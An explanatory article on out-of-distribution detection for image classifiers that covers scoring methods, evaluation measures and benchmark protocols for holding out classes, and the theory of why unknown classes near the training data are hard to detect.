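# Out-of-distribution test sets made from held-out classes, and why classes close to the training data are hard to detect

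## What an out-of-distribution test measures

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes in a classifier's training data. Inputs that belong to those classes are in-distribution (ID). For example, a classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs might receive a photograph of a fox, and a detector should flag it before anyone relies on the classifier's answer. Most of the research concerns images, but the problem also occurs with text, speech and genetic sequences.

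Testing an out-of-distribution detector requires inputs from classes the model was not trained on. Researchers can take these inputs from an unrelated dataset, or they can remove some classes from a single dataset before training and use them as the unknown classes at test time. These held-out classes tend to resemble the classes that remain in the training data, which usually makes them harder to detect than images from an unrelated dataset.

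### Why a classifier cannot decline to answer

The last layer of a neural-network classifier puts out one number per class, called a logit. With $K$ classes and logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities sum to one over the $K$ training classes, and the model predicts the class with the largest probability. The formula has no term for "none of these", so when the model is given the fox, the probabilities for cat and dog still add up to 100%, and it predicts whichever is larger. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* attributes such errors to the closed-set nature of deep networks. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) explains in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that a model trained on cats and dogs implicitly assumes no other classes exist.

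An unknown input such as the fox often gets a high probability for one class rather than something close to 50% for each. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute this to the exponential in the softmax formula, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. With two classes, logits of 2 and 0 give the top class a probability of 88%, and logits of 4 and 0 give it 98%. When they fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits, the average probability of the predicted digit was 91%.

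Two older remedies are to reject any input on which the classifier is unsure, and to add an extra "everything else" class. The survey *Learning and the Unknown* argues that neither is sufficient, because "uncertain is not unknown". A classifier may be unsure about a badly blurred cat even though cats are a known class, and in the digit experiment it was fairly confident about noise, which belonged to no known class. An "everything else" class needs training examples of everything else, which nobody can collect in full.

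A detector adds a score $S(x)$ and a threshold $\lambda$ to the classifier. In the rule given by *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the detector flags an input $x$ as OOD if $S(x) \geq \lambda$ and otherwise keeps the classifier's prediction. Lowering $\lambda$ catches more OOD inputs but also raises more false alarms. Many scores are higher for familiar inputs, so using them in this rule requires a minus sign.

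### Which kind of change the detector should flag

An input can differ from the training data in what it shows or in how it looks. In their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) call a change in the set of classes semantic shift. An example is an apple shown to a classifier for animals and vehicles. Covariate shift is a change in how the inputs look while the classes stay the same. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a blurry photograph of a dog, which a classifier should still label as a dog.

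The usual goal is to flag the apple and classify the dog. Here, an input is OOD if its label is outside the set of training labels, however ordinary the picture looks. Valdenegro-Toro also counts dogs of breeds missing from the training set as OOD. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions, such as medical image classification, where a cautious system might refuse any image that departs from its training conditions.

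### Three ways to score an input

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the score that still serves as the baseline, the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

$$\text{MSP}(x) = \max_k p_k$$

A low value counts as a sign that an input is OOD. Detection only requires unknown inputs to get lower values than known ones, and Hendrycks and Gimpel argue that they generally do. The probabilities don't have to be accurate in absolute terms, so the 91% in the noise experiment doesn't rule this method out.

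The maximum logit score (MLS) skips the softmax and takes the largest raw output:

$$\text{MLS}(x) = \max_k z_k$$

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) proposed the maximum logit score (MLS), under the name MaxLogit, as a new baseline for classifiers with many classes, but did not claim that it was mathematically new. MLS and MSP can disagree because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 10 and 8 give the same MSP as logits of 2 and 0, namely 88%, but the MLS is 10 for the first pair and 2 for the second. If a large logit means that the network has found strong evidence for a class, MSP discards that information. MSP can also be low because two classes are similar. A photograph that fits two dog breeds equally well, with logits of 10 for both and far lower values elsewhere, gets an MSP of about 50% even though the network has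 clearly detected a dog.

MLS has its own weakness, as *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out, because it uses only the largest logit. Whether the other logits help depends on the classifier and on the unknowns, so we can't tell from the formulas alone which score is better.

The third score looks further back in the network. Before the last layer computes the logits, the network has reduced the image to a list of numbers, its features $f(x)$. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, take the features of all training images and compute the average $\mu_c$ for each class $c$, together with one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how features vary around their class averages. The score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average,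 in its squared form:

$$D(x) = \min_c \, (f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

A large distance counts as a sign that an input is OOD. The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to differences from the class average in directions where the training data vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An input 2 units from the class average along only the first feature has a squared distance of $(2/2)^2 = 1$. An input 2 units away along only the second has a squared distance of $(2/0.5)^2 = 16$.

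Lee and colleagues use an input's distance from the class averages instead of its softmax confidence. The softmax gives high confidence to an input that is far from all the training data if the input is also far from the boundary between two classes, but such an input is still far from the class averages. The method uses the training images once, to estimate the averages and the covariance, and does not require retraining the classifier.

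### Turning scores into a result

In a test, the detector scores in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) images, and the result measures how well those scores separate the two groups. Accuracy is a poor summary because a detector that never flags anything is nearly always right when OOD images are rare.

The most common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs correctly flagged against the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged, at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a more OOD-like score than a randomly chosen ID input. Random scoring gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

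Suppose three ID images have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and three OOD images have confidences of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3. There are nine pairs of one ID and one OOD image, and a pair is correctly ordered if the ID image has the higher confidence. The ID images at 0.9 and 0.8 have higher confidence than all three OOD images, which gives six correctly ordered pairs. The ID image at 0.6 adds two more, because its confidence is above 0.4 and 0.3 but below 0.7. So 8 of the 9 pairs are correctly ordered, and the AUROC is 89%. The AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it would still be 89% if all six were compressed into the range between 0.93 and 0.99 without changing their order.

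Someone who deploys a detector has to pick one threshold, however, and FPR@95 describes performance at a single point. It is the false positive rate, meaning the share of negatives that the detector wrongly calls positive, at the threshold where it correctly identifies 95% of the positives. Here the literature has a trap, because authors disagree about which group is positive. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR@95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the unknowns. Lee and colleagues count ID inputs as positive. Under their convention the false positives are unknowns that slip through when the detector accepts 95% of the ID inputs. (They print the complement, the share of unknowns caught.)

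The two versions can differ substantially, as they do if the OOD confidence of 0.4 in the example is changed to 0.65. With only three images in each group, reaching 95% requires all three. To catch every OOD image, the detector must flag everything at 0.7 or below, which includes one of the three ID images (33%). To accept every ID image, it must accept everything at 0.6 or above, which includes two of the three OOD images (67%). The AUROC is 7 out of 9, or 78%, whichever group is treated as positive.

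From here on, OOD is the positive class, and FPR@95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of the OOD inputs. A figure that treats ID as the positive class needs a label, because converting between the two requires the underlying scores.

Average precision summarises the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags. With the inputs listed from most to least OOD-like, average precision is the mean of the precisions at each OOD input, where that input and everything above it are flagged. The original six confidences give precisions of 1, 1 and 3/4, so the average is 92%. If each ID image is replaced with ten copies of itself, the AUROC remains 89%, but the third OOD image now comes after ten false alarms, so its precision drops to 3/13 and the average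 precision falls to 74%. This sensitivity to the mix is useful if the test has the same proportion of OOD inputs as real use, but it makes tests with different proportions harder to compare. Hendrycks and Gimpel, who report the closely related area under the precision-recall curve, print a random detector's score beside each value.

None of these measures takes in whether the classifier labels the known inputs correctly. That is closed-set accuracy, and authors report it separately.

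### Two sources of unknown inputs

The same detector can get very different results with different unknowns, so the choice of unknowns is part of what the test measures. Two ways of choosing them became common over the same period.

Hendrycks and Gimpel mostly took their unknown examples from other datasets. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small colour photographs with 10 and 100 classes, they used photographs of scenes from the SUN dataset. For the digit classifier, they used handwritten characters from Omniglot and printed letters from notMNIST, among others. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". It says they used existing public datasets because these made evaluation easier, and because earlier work on anomaly detection had often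 relied on poor or proprietary data.

Holding out classes is a practice from open-set recognition, the task of classifying known classes correctly while rejecting inputs from unknown ones. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues formally defined this task in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). They started from the support vector machine, a classifier that in its simplest form divides the space of inputs with a plane. It labels everything on one side "dog", however far it lies from any dog in the training data, so a raccoon can easily end up there. They defined open space risk as the fraction of the region labelled "dog" that lies far from the training examples, and asked for a classifier that keeps both this risk and the ordinary training error small. They argued that a test of such a classifier has to include classes that the experimenters know but have "excluded from training".

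Both founding papers took their unknown classes from the same dataset as the known classes in some experiments and from a different dataset in others. In their face experiments, Scheirer and colleagues used 12 people from a dataset as the known classes and 82 others from the same dataset as unknowns. In their object experiments, the unknown test images came from a second dataset. Hendrycks and Gimpel held out subjects in their text experiments, including 5 of the 20 groups in a collection of newsgroup posts. The division between the two practices became stricter later. Yang and colleagues describe it as a difference in benchmark customs between communities that work on the same problem. Their example of the open-set custom is to train on six of the ten handwritten digits and use the other four as unknowns.

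Scheirer and colleagues also proposed a number for how open a test is:

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times \text{training classes}}{\text{testing classes} + \text{target classes}}}$$

The target classes are those the system should identify. For the digit split, with 6 training classes, 10 testing classes and 6 target classes, openness is $1 - \sqrt{12/16}$, or about 13%. The formula uses only the number of classes, so openness would be the same if four kinds of landscape replaced the four held-out digits.

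### Near and far unknowns

Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, distinguish near-OOD, where the known and unknown data are meaningfully similar, from far-OOD, where they are unrelated. In their medical example, a patient with an unusual combination of pathologies is near-OOD, and a completely broken sensor is far-OOD. They expect such patients to turn up more often than broken sensors, which is a plausible judgement rather than a measurement. They also concede that the choice of an outlier dataset is subjective, and want authors to state how similar it is to the training data.

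*Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) introduces the distinction between near-OOD and far-OOD tests with the standard pair of examples. Both use a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, whose classes include mammals, fish, flowers, trees, household devices and vehicles. The far-OOD test uses pictures of house numbers from the Street View House Numbers dataset (SVHN) as the unknowns, and the near-OOD test uses the ten classes of CIFAR-10: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has classes closely related to deer and trucks, but nothing in it has much in common with a photograph of a digit on a wall.

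*RankOOD* (2025) still separates near-OOD from far-OOD in its result tables, reports AUROC and FPR@95 for each, and includes MSP among its baselines. The distinction between near and far does not match the distinction between held-out classes and separate datasets. CIFAR-10 is formally a separate dataset from CIFAR-100, but both contain small photographs of everyday objects from the same larger collection, so testing with the pair is much like holding out ten classes from a single dataset.

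## How to build a test set by holding out classes

Researchers take unknown classes from the same source as the training data mainly to keep everything except the classes constant. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, argue that the standard tests of the time failed to do this. CIFAR-10 consists of photographs with an object in the foreground, and researchers tested detectors trained on it with random noise, scenes from LSUN and house numbers from SVHN. Low-level image statistics are enough to tell all of these from CIFAR-10. Even a second dataset of objects would differ in more than its classes, because every dataset carries traces of how people collected and processed it, such as camera and compression artefacts. A detector that reacts only to these differences, which are a form of covariate shift, would do well in the test and badly in use.

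To test how well such cues work on their own, Ahmed and Courville built a detector that ignores objects. They fitted a mixture of three Gaussians (bell-shaped curves) to the pixel values of CIFAR-10, one colour channel at a time, and treated an image as OOD if its pixel values were unlikely under this mixture. The detector's average precision was 99.8% on resized LSUN scenes. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, it was 96.8% for cropped images and 99.0% for resized ones. When they instead held out CIFAR-10 classes one at a time, its mean average precision was 11.2%.

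Random guessing gives an average precision of 10% in the held-out test, because the held-out class makes up 10% of the test images. Ahmed and Courville don't report the corresponding figure for the other datasets, but it would be 50% for an OOD set as large as the CIFAR-10 test set. The drop from 99% to 11% is therefore partly due to a change in the proportion of OOD images. Even so, the detector was nearly perfect on most of the other datasets and close to random guessing on the held-out classes.

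The exception was a set of patches cropped from LSUN scenes, where the average precision was only 58.1%. Most of these patches have a uniform colour and texture, so their pixel values fall well within the range of CIFAR-10. Measuring how many edges each image contains raised the average precision to about 87.5%, again without recognising objects. The experiment shows that a detector can pass these tests on superficial cues, though Ahmed and Courville call it only a possibility that neural-network detectors do so.

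Which changes matter depends on the task. A kitchen with a bed in the middle is an anomaly for a system that classifies scenes, but a system that recognises objects should still recognise the bed. Holding out object classes is therefore the right test only for the object recogniser.

### Splitting a dataset at random

In *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images*, Neal, Olson and colleagues (2018) describe the most widely used procedure. For CIFAR-10, they randomly choose six of the ten classes as the known classes and train a classifier on those alone. They then test it on images from all ten classes, counting every image from the other four as OOD. They do this for five random partitions, training a new classifier each time, and average the results.

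Krizhevsky, who distributes the dataset, gives 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images per class. The six known classes therefore supply 30,000 training images and 6,000 ID test images, and the four unknown classes supply 4,000 OOD test images. The 20,000 training images of the unknown classes stay out of the experiment. There are

$$\binom{10}{4} = 210$$

ways to choose the four unknown classes, so five partitions cover about 2% of the possibilities.

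Splitting a single dataset by class also keeps the original boundaries between classes. Krizhevsky describes the CIFAR-10 classes as "completely mutually exclusive". The truck class contains only big trucks, and neither it nor the automobile class includes pickup trucks. Classes from two separate datasets, however, may overlap. Ahmed and Courville point out that TinyImageNet contains species of dogs, cats, frogs and birds, all of which are CIFAR-10 classes. If a model is trained on CIFAR-10, a test that treats TinyImageNet as OOD will count some animals from the training classes as unknown unless someone removes them.

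Neal and colleagues use the same six-to-four split for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and house numbers. For TinyImageNet, they train on 20 classes and use the other 180 as unknowns. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the benchmark, includes a split of CIFAR-100 into 50 known and 50 unknown classes.

Holding out classes can produce an easy or a hard test set, depending on the dataset. Neal and colleagues used the same procedure on four datasets, with a small network and MSP as the score. They measured an AUROC of 97.8% on handwritten digits, 88.6% on house numbers, 67.7% on CIFAR-10 and 57.7% on TinyImageNet, where random scoring would give 50%.

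### Leaving out one class at a time

Ahmed and Courville recommend, as a default, holding out each class in turn and training a new classifier on the rest. On CIFAR-10, each classifier learns nine classes from 45,000 images and is tested on 9,000 ID images and 1,000 OOD images. Ten rounds cover every choice of held-out class, so there is no need to sample partitions.

They ran this test on CIFAR-10 and on STL-10, which has the same ten classes except for monkeys in place of frogs. On CIFAR-10, MSP reached an average precision of 34.9%, where random guessing gives 10%. The result depended heavily on the held-out class, from 49.1% for deer and 46.6% for birds to 25.4% for dogs and 14.1% for automobiles. On STL-10 the average was 21.1%, ranging from 14.5% for cars to 29.1% for birds. The classifiers labelled 96% of the known images correctly on CIFAR-10 and 86% on STL-10, so even an accurate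 classifier missed many unknowns or raised many false alarms.

Animals and vehicles are still fairly different, and Ahmed and Courville wanted tests closer to the uses they had in mind, such as a naturalist's app that refers unfamiliar species to an expert instead of assigning them to known ones, or a diagnostic tool that detects pathologies absent from its training data. They built five subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with a hierarchy of categories. The subsets cover hound dogs, cars, snakes, spiders and fungi, and each contains closely related classes. To choose them, Ahmed and Courville started from the twenty categories with the most members and inspected the images by hand. They rejected beetles, for example, because the labels for leaf beetles and ladybugs sometimes overlapped.

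Each class has roughly 1,300 training images and 50 test images. Leaving out each class in turn gave these averages for MSP:

| Subset | Classes | Average precision of random guessing | Average precision of MSP | Accuracy on the known classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hound dogs | 12 | 8.3% | 23.9% | 85.1% |
| Cars | 10 | 10.0% | 21.5% | 77.2% |
| Snakes | 9 | 11.1% | 18.6% | 69.7% |
| Spiders | 6 | 16.7% | 21.2% | 68.4% |
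| Fungi | 6 | 16.7% | 42.6% | 88.2% |

Spiders and fungi have the same number of classes, but MSP was barely better than guessing on spiders and far better on fungi. Part of the reason may be that the classifier mislabels almost a third of the known spiders. It probably has low confidence on many of them, so low confidence is weak evidence that a spider belongs to a new class.

Scores vary more between individual classes than between the averages. Stinkhorns, a kind of fungus, reached 52.4%, while ambulances reached 11.1%, about one percentage point above random guessing. *Argiope aurantia*, a garden spider, scored 13.0%, below the 16.7% expected from random guessing, which suggests that the classifier was often more confident about this unknown spider than about the known ones. These per-class figures are rough because each is based on only 50 OOD images and three training runs.

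Ahmed and Courville also tried to improve the classifier itself by adding a second training task, predicting how far an image had been rotated, which they hoped would teach it more about the shape of objects. On CIFAR-10 this raised the average precision of MSP from 34.9% to 40.2% and the accuracy from 96.0% to 96.8%. Hiding a random patch near the centre of each training image raised the accuracy to 96.3% but lowered the average precision to 34.4%. On the ImageNet subsets, where the classes are closer together, the rotation task added less than two points.

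### Taking the unknowns from a related dataset

Neal and colleagues also combined two datasets in the CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 tests. They train on the four CIFAR-10 classes that are not animals (airplane, automobile, ship and truck) and draw 10 or 50 unknown classes from the animals in CIFAR-100, so that the known and unknown classes don't overlap. Only the unknown classes vary.

Later papers describe this protocol inconsistently. *Class Anchor Clustering* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2020) keeps the rule about animals, but *Spatial Location Constraint Prototype Loss for Open Set Recognition* (2021) describes the four known classes as a random sample from CIFAR-10 and the unknowns as a random sample from CIFAR-100. Taken literally, that would be a different and probably harder test, because deer might be among the known classes and a close relative of deer among the unknowns. For TinyImageNet,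 Neal and colleagues shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels, while Miller and colleagues list them at 64 by 64. Results under the same benchmark name are comparable only if the classes and image sizes match.

The remaining procedure uses an entire related dataset as the unknown classes. For example, a classifier is trained on all of CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100. Both datasets come from a collection called Tiny Images. Zhang and colleagues favour this arrangement because it keeps the difference in style small without removing any classes from the training set, which keeps all 50,000 images. Anyone who already has a CIFAR-10 classifier can also test it without training a new one. However, the experimenter has to check the two datasets' class lists against each other, which isn't necessary when splitting a single dataset.

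### Which relatives stay in the training set

How close a held-out class is to the training data depends on which classes remain in training. If the experimenter holds out dogs and keeps cats, the classifier may well assign a photograph of a dog to the cat class with high confidence, because both are small furry animals with four legs. If the experimenter holds out every animal and trains only on airplanes, automobiles, ships and trucks, the same photograph resembles none of the training classes.

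The scores reported by Neal and colleagues fit this account. MSP reached an AUROC of 81.6% on CIFAR+10, where all the known classes are vehicles and all the unknown classes are animals, compared with 67.7% on random splits of CIFAR-10 into six known and four unknown classes. The difference may not be due to similarity alone, because the CIFAR+10 classifier also has fewer classes to learn. But openness is 33% for CIFAR+10 and 13% for the six-to-four splits, so by that measure CIFAR+10 should have been the harder test. Miller and colleagues likewise say that difficulty depends on the visual similarity of known and unknown classes as well as on openness.

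The leave-one-out results show a similar pattern, but with exceptions that make a person's list of related classes only a rough guide to what a network will confuse. Automobiles are the hardest class to detect on CIFAR-10, at 14.1%, and have trucks as an obvious relative. Trucks are also hard to detect when automobiles stay in training, but less so, at 27.2%, so the relation is not symmetric. Cats are easier to detect than dogs, at 38.1% against 25.4%, although each is the other's nearest relative. Deer are the easiest class to detect, even though horses stay in training.

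Accuracy on the known classes is also a rough guide to how hard the missing class is to detect. When Ahmed and Courville left out one class at a time, accuracy on the other nine rose to 97.1% without cats and 96.6% without dogs, but stayed between 95.6% and 96.1% for every other missing class. Evidently, the network often confuses cats and dogs when it is trained on both. Removing automobiles brought no such gain, which suggests that a network trained on both automobiles and trucks can separate them well. Yet a network trained without automobiles almost completely fails to detect them as new.

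A random split leaves it to chance whether similar classes are separated. Of the 210 ways to split CIFAR-10 into six training classes and four held-out classes, 112 separate cat from dog, and 112 separate automobile from truck. Sixty splits separate both pairs, and 46 separate neither. Five random splits can easily include too many of one kind.

A single fixed split carries a greater risk. *Open Horizons* (2025) uses the first six CIFAR-10 classes as the known ones. In the dataset's alphabetical order these are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer and dog, which leaves frog, horse, ship and truck as unknowns. This split can test whether a detector that knows automobiles flags trucks as unknown, but not whether one that knows cats flags dogs, because cats and dogs are both in the training set. A more deliberate approach is to measure the similarity between classes first and grade the splits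 by it.

### Keeping the unknowns unknown

A held-out class is a fair test only if the detector was developed without it, so its images must be kept out of both training and tuning. For example, ODIN, a refinement of MSP, requires the experimenter to choose a temperature that rescales the logits and the size of a small change to the input image. If these values are chosen because they work best on the test unknowns, the result will be too optimistic. Zhang and colleagues report that several early papers chose settings on test data, including the papers that introduced ODIN and Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector. Ahmed and Courville avoided the problem by fixing both ODIN settings in advance for every experiment.

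Some methods also train on examples of unknown images, called training outliers. This is legitimate as long as their classes differ from the classes in the test. If they overlap, the network has learnt what the test unknowns look like, and the task becomes ordinary supervised classification. Zhang and colleagues admit that the first version of OpenOOD made this mistake. For their own version, they require strictly separate classes for training outliers, tuning and testing. To find outliers for the CIFAR classifiers, they started with the 800 ImageNet classes that do not occur in TinyImageNet and removed 203 that were related to CIFAR classes, leaving 597. They also set aside 20 TinyImageNet classes for tuning and left them out of the test.

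The same rule requires a second split when all the classes come from one small dataset. *Open-Set Recognition with Gradient-Based Representations* (2022) divides CIFAR-10 into six known and four unknown classes, then divides the six into four treated as known and two treated as unknown. The detector learns from these six classes, and the four real unknowns appear only in the final test. This leaves the detector just two classes from which to learn what an unknown looks like. These detectors stayed below 90% accuracy on their validation set and did worse on the real unknowns.

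The rule that held-out classes must not appear in the training data also applies to pretraining, since a huge image collection used for pretraining may contain those classes.

### Reporting several splits

Across Neal and colleagues' five partitions of CIFAR-10, MSP had an AUROC of 67.7% with a standard deviation of 3.8 points, and their own method reached 69.9% with the same standard deviation. The result therefore depended more on the partition than on the method. A gap of two points means very little if each paper draws its own partitions, but it can be real if both methods run on the same partitions and one wins on nearly all of them.

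For this reason some authors reuse partitions that others have published. *Open-set Recognition via Augmentation-based Similarity Learning* (2022) takes its splits from Miller and colleagues. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, take theirs from a competing method and plot the result of each split along with the average. Showing each split is good practice because an average over five splits can hide one on which a detector fails.

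Ahmed and Courville also want many trials because staying within one dataset removes most, but not all, of the differences in camera and curation between classes. Ringneck snakes are small, so people usually photograph them in their hands, and most pictures of race cars show a race track. A detector could flag a ringneck snake because of the hand. Neither class stood out much. MSP scored 20.2% on ringneck snakes against an average of 18.6% for all snakes, and 22.5% on race cars against 21.5% for all cars. But a single fixed split might happen to contain several such classes and favour a detector that exploits backgrounds.

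### Choosing a measure for the mix

The proportion of unknown images differs greatly between the procedures. The table below assumes the experimenter uses all the test images of the chosen classes.

| Test | Training images | ID test images | OOD test images | Share of unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one class left out | 45,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, six known and four unknown | 30,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 40% |
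| CIFAR-100, 50 known and 50 unknown | 25,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 against all of CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| TinyImageNet, 20 known and 180 unknown | 10,000 | 2,000 | 18,000 | 90% |

The last column also gives the average precision of random guessing, so a score of 45% would be good with one CIFAR-10 class left out but worse than guessing on TinyImageNet.

Suppose a detector catches 80% of the unknowns and wrongly flags 10% of the known images. With one CIFAR-10 class left out, it flags 800 unknowns and 900 known images, so fewer than half of its alarms are correct. On the six-to-four split, it flags 3,200 unknowns and 600 known images, so 84% of its alarms are correct. On TinyImageNet, almost 99% are correct. The detector's two error rates, and therefore its point on the ROC curve, are the same in all three cases.

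Neal and colleagues chose the AUROC because nobody knows during training how common the unknowns will be. Ahmed and Courville rejected it because they expect unknowns to be rare in practice, and the AUROC doesn't show how many false alarms a person would have to sort through for each real discovery. Rejecting it makes sense if the test has a realistic share of unknowns, but a rare species is unlikely to make up 40% of the photographs people upload, let alone 90%.

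Miller and colleagues also report the correct classification rate, which takes into account errors on the known classes. It is the share of known images that the system both accepts and labels correctly, at a chosen rate of wrongly accepted unknown images.

### What holding out classes costs

Holding out classes leaves the classifier with fewer classes to distinguish. A random split leaves 6 of 10 classes in CIFAR-10 and 20 of 200 in TinyImageNet. Zhang and colleagues accept that such splits suit the study of near-OOD detection, because the style of the images hardly changes, but they consider them less representative of real use. A system that distinguishes a thousand kinds of object may meet unknown objects that resemble several of its classes at once, which is hard to study with a six-class classifier.

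Researchers also have to train the classifier from scratch for every split. Yang, Wang and colleagues note that a class split means training on a non-standard, reduced dataset, whereas OOD benchmarks usually leave the training set whole. Leaving out each CIFAR-10 class in turn, with three runs per class, takes 30 trained networks for one set of results. Doing the same for the 43 classes in the five ImageNet subsets takes 129.

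Vaze and colleagues criticise the standard splits for being small and for not defining what counts as a new class. The original labels divide classes by convention. ImageNet separates beagles from basset hounds, while CIFAR-10 puts all dogs in one class, so a detector that flags an unfamiliar breed would be right under ImageNet's labels and wrong under CIFAR-10's. Vaze and colleagues suggest using datasets of birds, cars and aircraft, where classes are more clearly defined.

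## Theory: why classes close to the training data are hard to detect

A held-out class can be hard to detect because its images overlap with those of the training classes, so some inputs could have come from either and no detector can sort them reliably. It can also be hard to detect because the classifier never learned the features that distinguish it, even though the images differ plainly. Training the classifier differently may teach it those features, but it can't remove overlap between the classes.

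### When the classes overlap

Suppose every input is a single number. The known inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the unknown inputs follow one with mean $d$ and the same standard deviation. The larger the number, the more likely it is to be an unknown, so the best possible score is the number itself. For a random unknown $X_{\text{out}}$ and a random known input $X_{\text{in}}$, the difference $X_{\text{out}} - X_{\text{in}}$ is normal with mean $d$ and variance 2, which gives

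$$\text{AUROC} = P(X_{\text{out}} - X_{\text{in}} > 0) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With many features and equal covariances, the same formula holds if $d$ is the Mahalanobis distance (not squared) between the two means.

| Distance $d$ | Best possible AUROC | FPR@95 of the same detector | AUROC if the direction is unknown |
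|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 87% | 54% |
| 1 | 76% | 74% | 64% |
| 2 | 92% | 36% | 86% |
| 3 | 98% | 9% | 97% |

At $d = 1$, even the best possible detector flags 74% of the known inputs when it is set to catch 95% of the unknowns.

The last column is closer to the real task. A detector built only from known inputs has no information about which side of 0 the unknowns are on, so it has to use $|x|$ as its score, which counts large deviations in either direction as evidence of an unknown. The AUROC then falls to $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})^2 + (1-\Phi(d/\sqrt{2}))^2$. The drop is 12 points at $d = 1$ but less than 2 points at $d = 3$, so lacking the direction hurts detection most when the unknowns are close.

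*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the pair with $d = 2$ to show that a model that describes the training data well need not be a good detector. Suppose a detector models the known inputs as a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and flags inputs that are improbable under it. The correct value, $\mu = 0$, is equivalent to scoring by $|x|$ and gives an AUROC of 86%. If $\mu$ moves towards minus infinity, the model describes the known inputs very badly, but the AUROC rises to the maximum of 92% because larger values of $x$ are now always less probable under the model.

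### What a detector can learn from known classes alone

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) study the problem using probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory, which concerns whether an algorithm is guaranteed to approach the best achievable result as its training data grow. They consider a collection of problems, each with an ID distribution, an OOD distribution and a mixing proportion. The algorithm receives only labelled ID examples and picks a rule $h$ from a fixed set of rules, the hypothesis space. Detection is learnable if one algorithm approaches the best rule in that space on every problem in the collection.

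If a share $\alpha$ of the test inputs is unknown, the expected error of a rule is

$$R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

where $R^{\text{in}}$ is its error on known inputs and $R^{\text{out}}$ its error on unknown ones. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable only if

$$\inf_h R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

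for every problem and every $\alpha$ below 1. Here $\inf$ means the lowest value that the rules can approach. The right-hand side may use one rule for the known inputs and another for the unknowns, while the left-hand side has to use the same rule for both. The condition therefore requires a single rule that does about as well on each group as the best specialist. For a single pair of ID and OOD distributions the condition is also sufficient.

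Overlap breaks this condition, as the normal distributions show. A rule that flags nothing makes no errors on the known inputs (if there is only one known class), and a rule that flags everything makes no errors on the unknowns, so the right-hand side is zero. But with $d = 1$ and equal numbers of known and unknown inputs, the best single rule flags everything above 0.5 and is wrong 31% of the time. The best threshold also depends on $\alpha$. If only 10% of the inputs are unknown, it rises from 0.5 to 2.7. ID training data contain no information about $\alpha$, so any threshold the algorithm picks will be wrong for some mixtures. Detection is therefore not learnable over the collection of all possible problems for any nontrivial hypothesis space.

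Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility theorem that can apply even when no input could be both ID and OOD. It applies if the hypothesis space has a finite VC dimension (the largest number of inputs that its rules can divide in every possible way), if every input is flagged as OOD by at least one rule, and if there is no limit to how many distinct inputs a rule can accept. Intuitively, a finite training set always leaves gaps between its examples, and an unknown class could lie in any of them.

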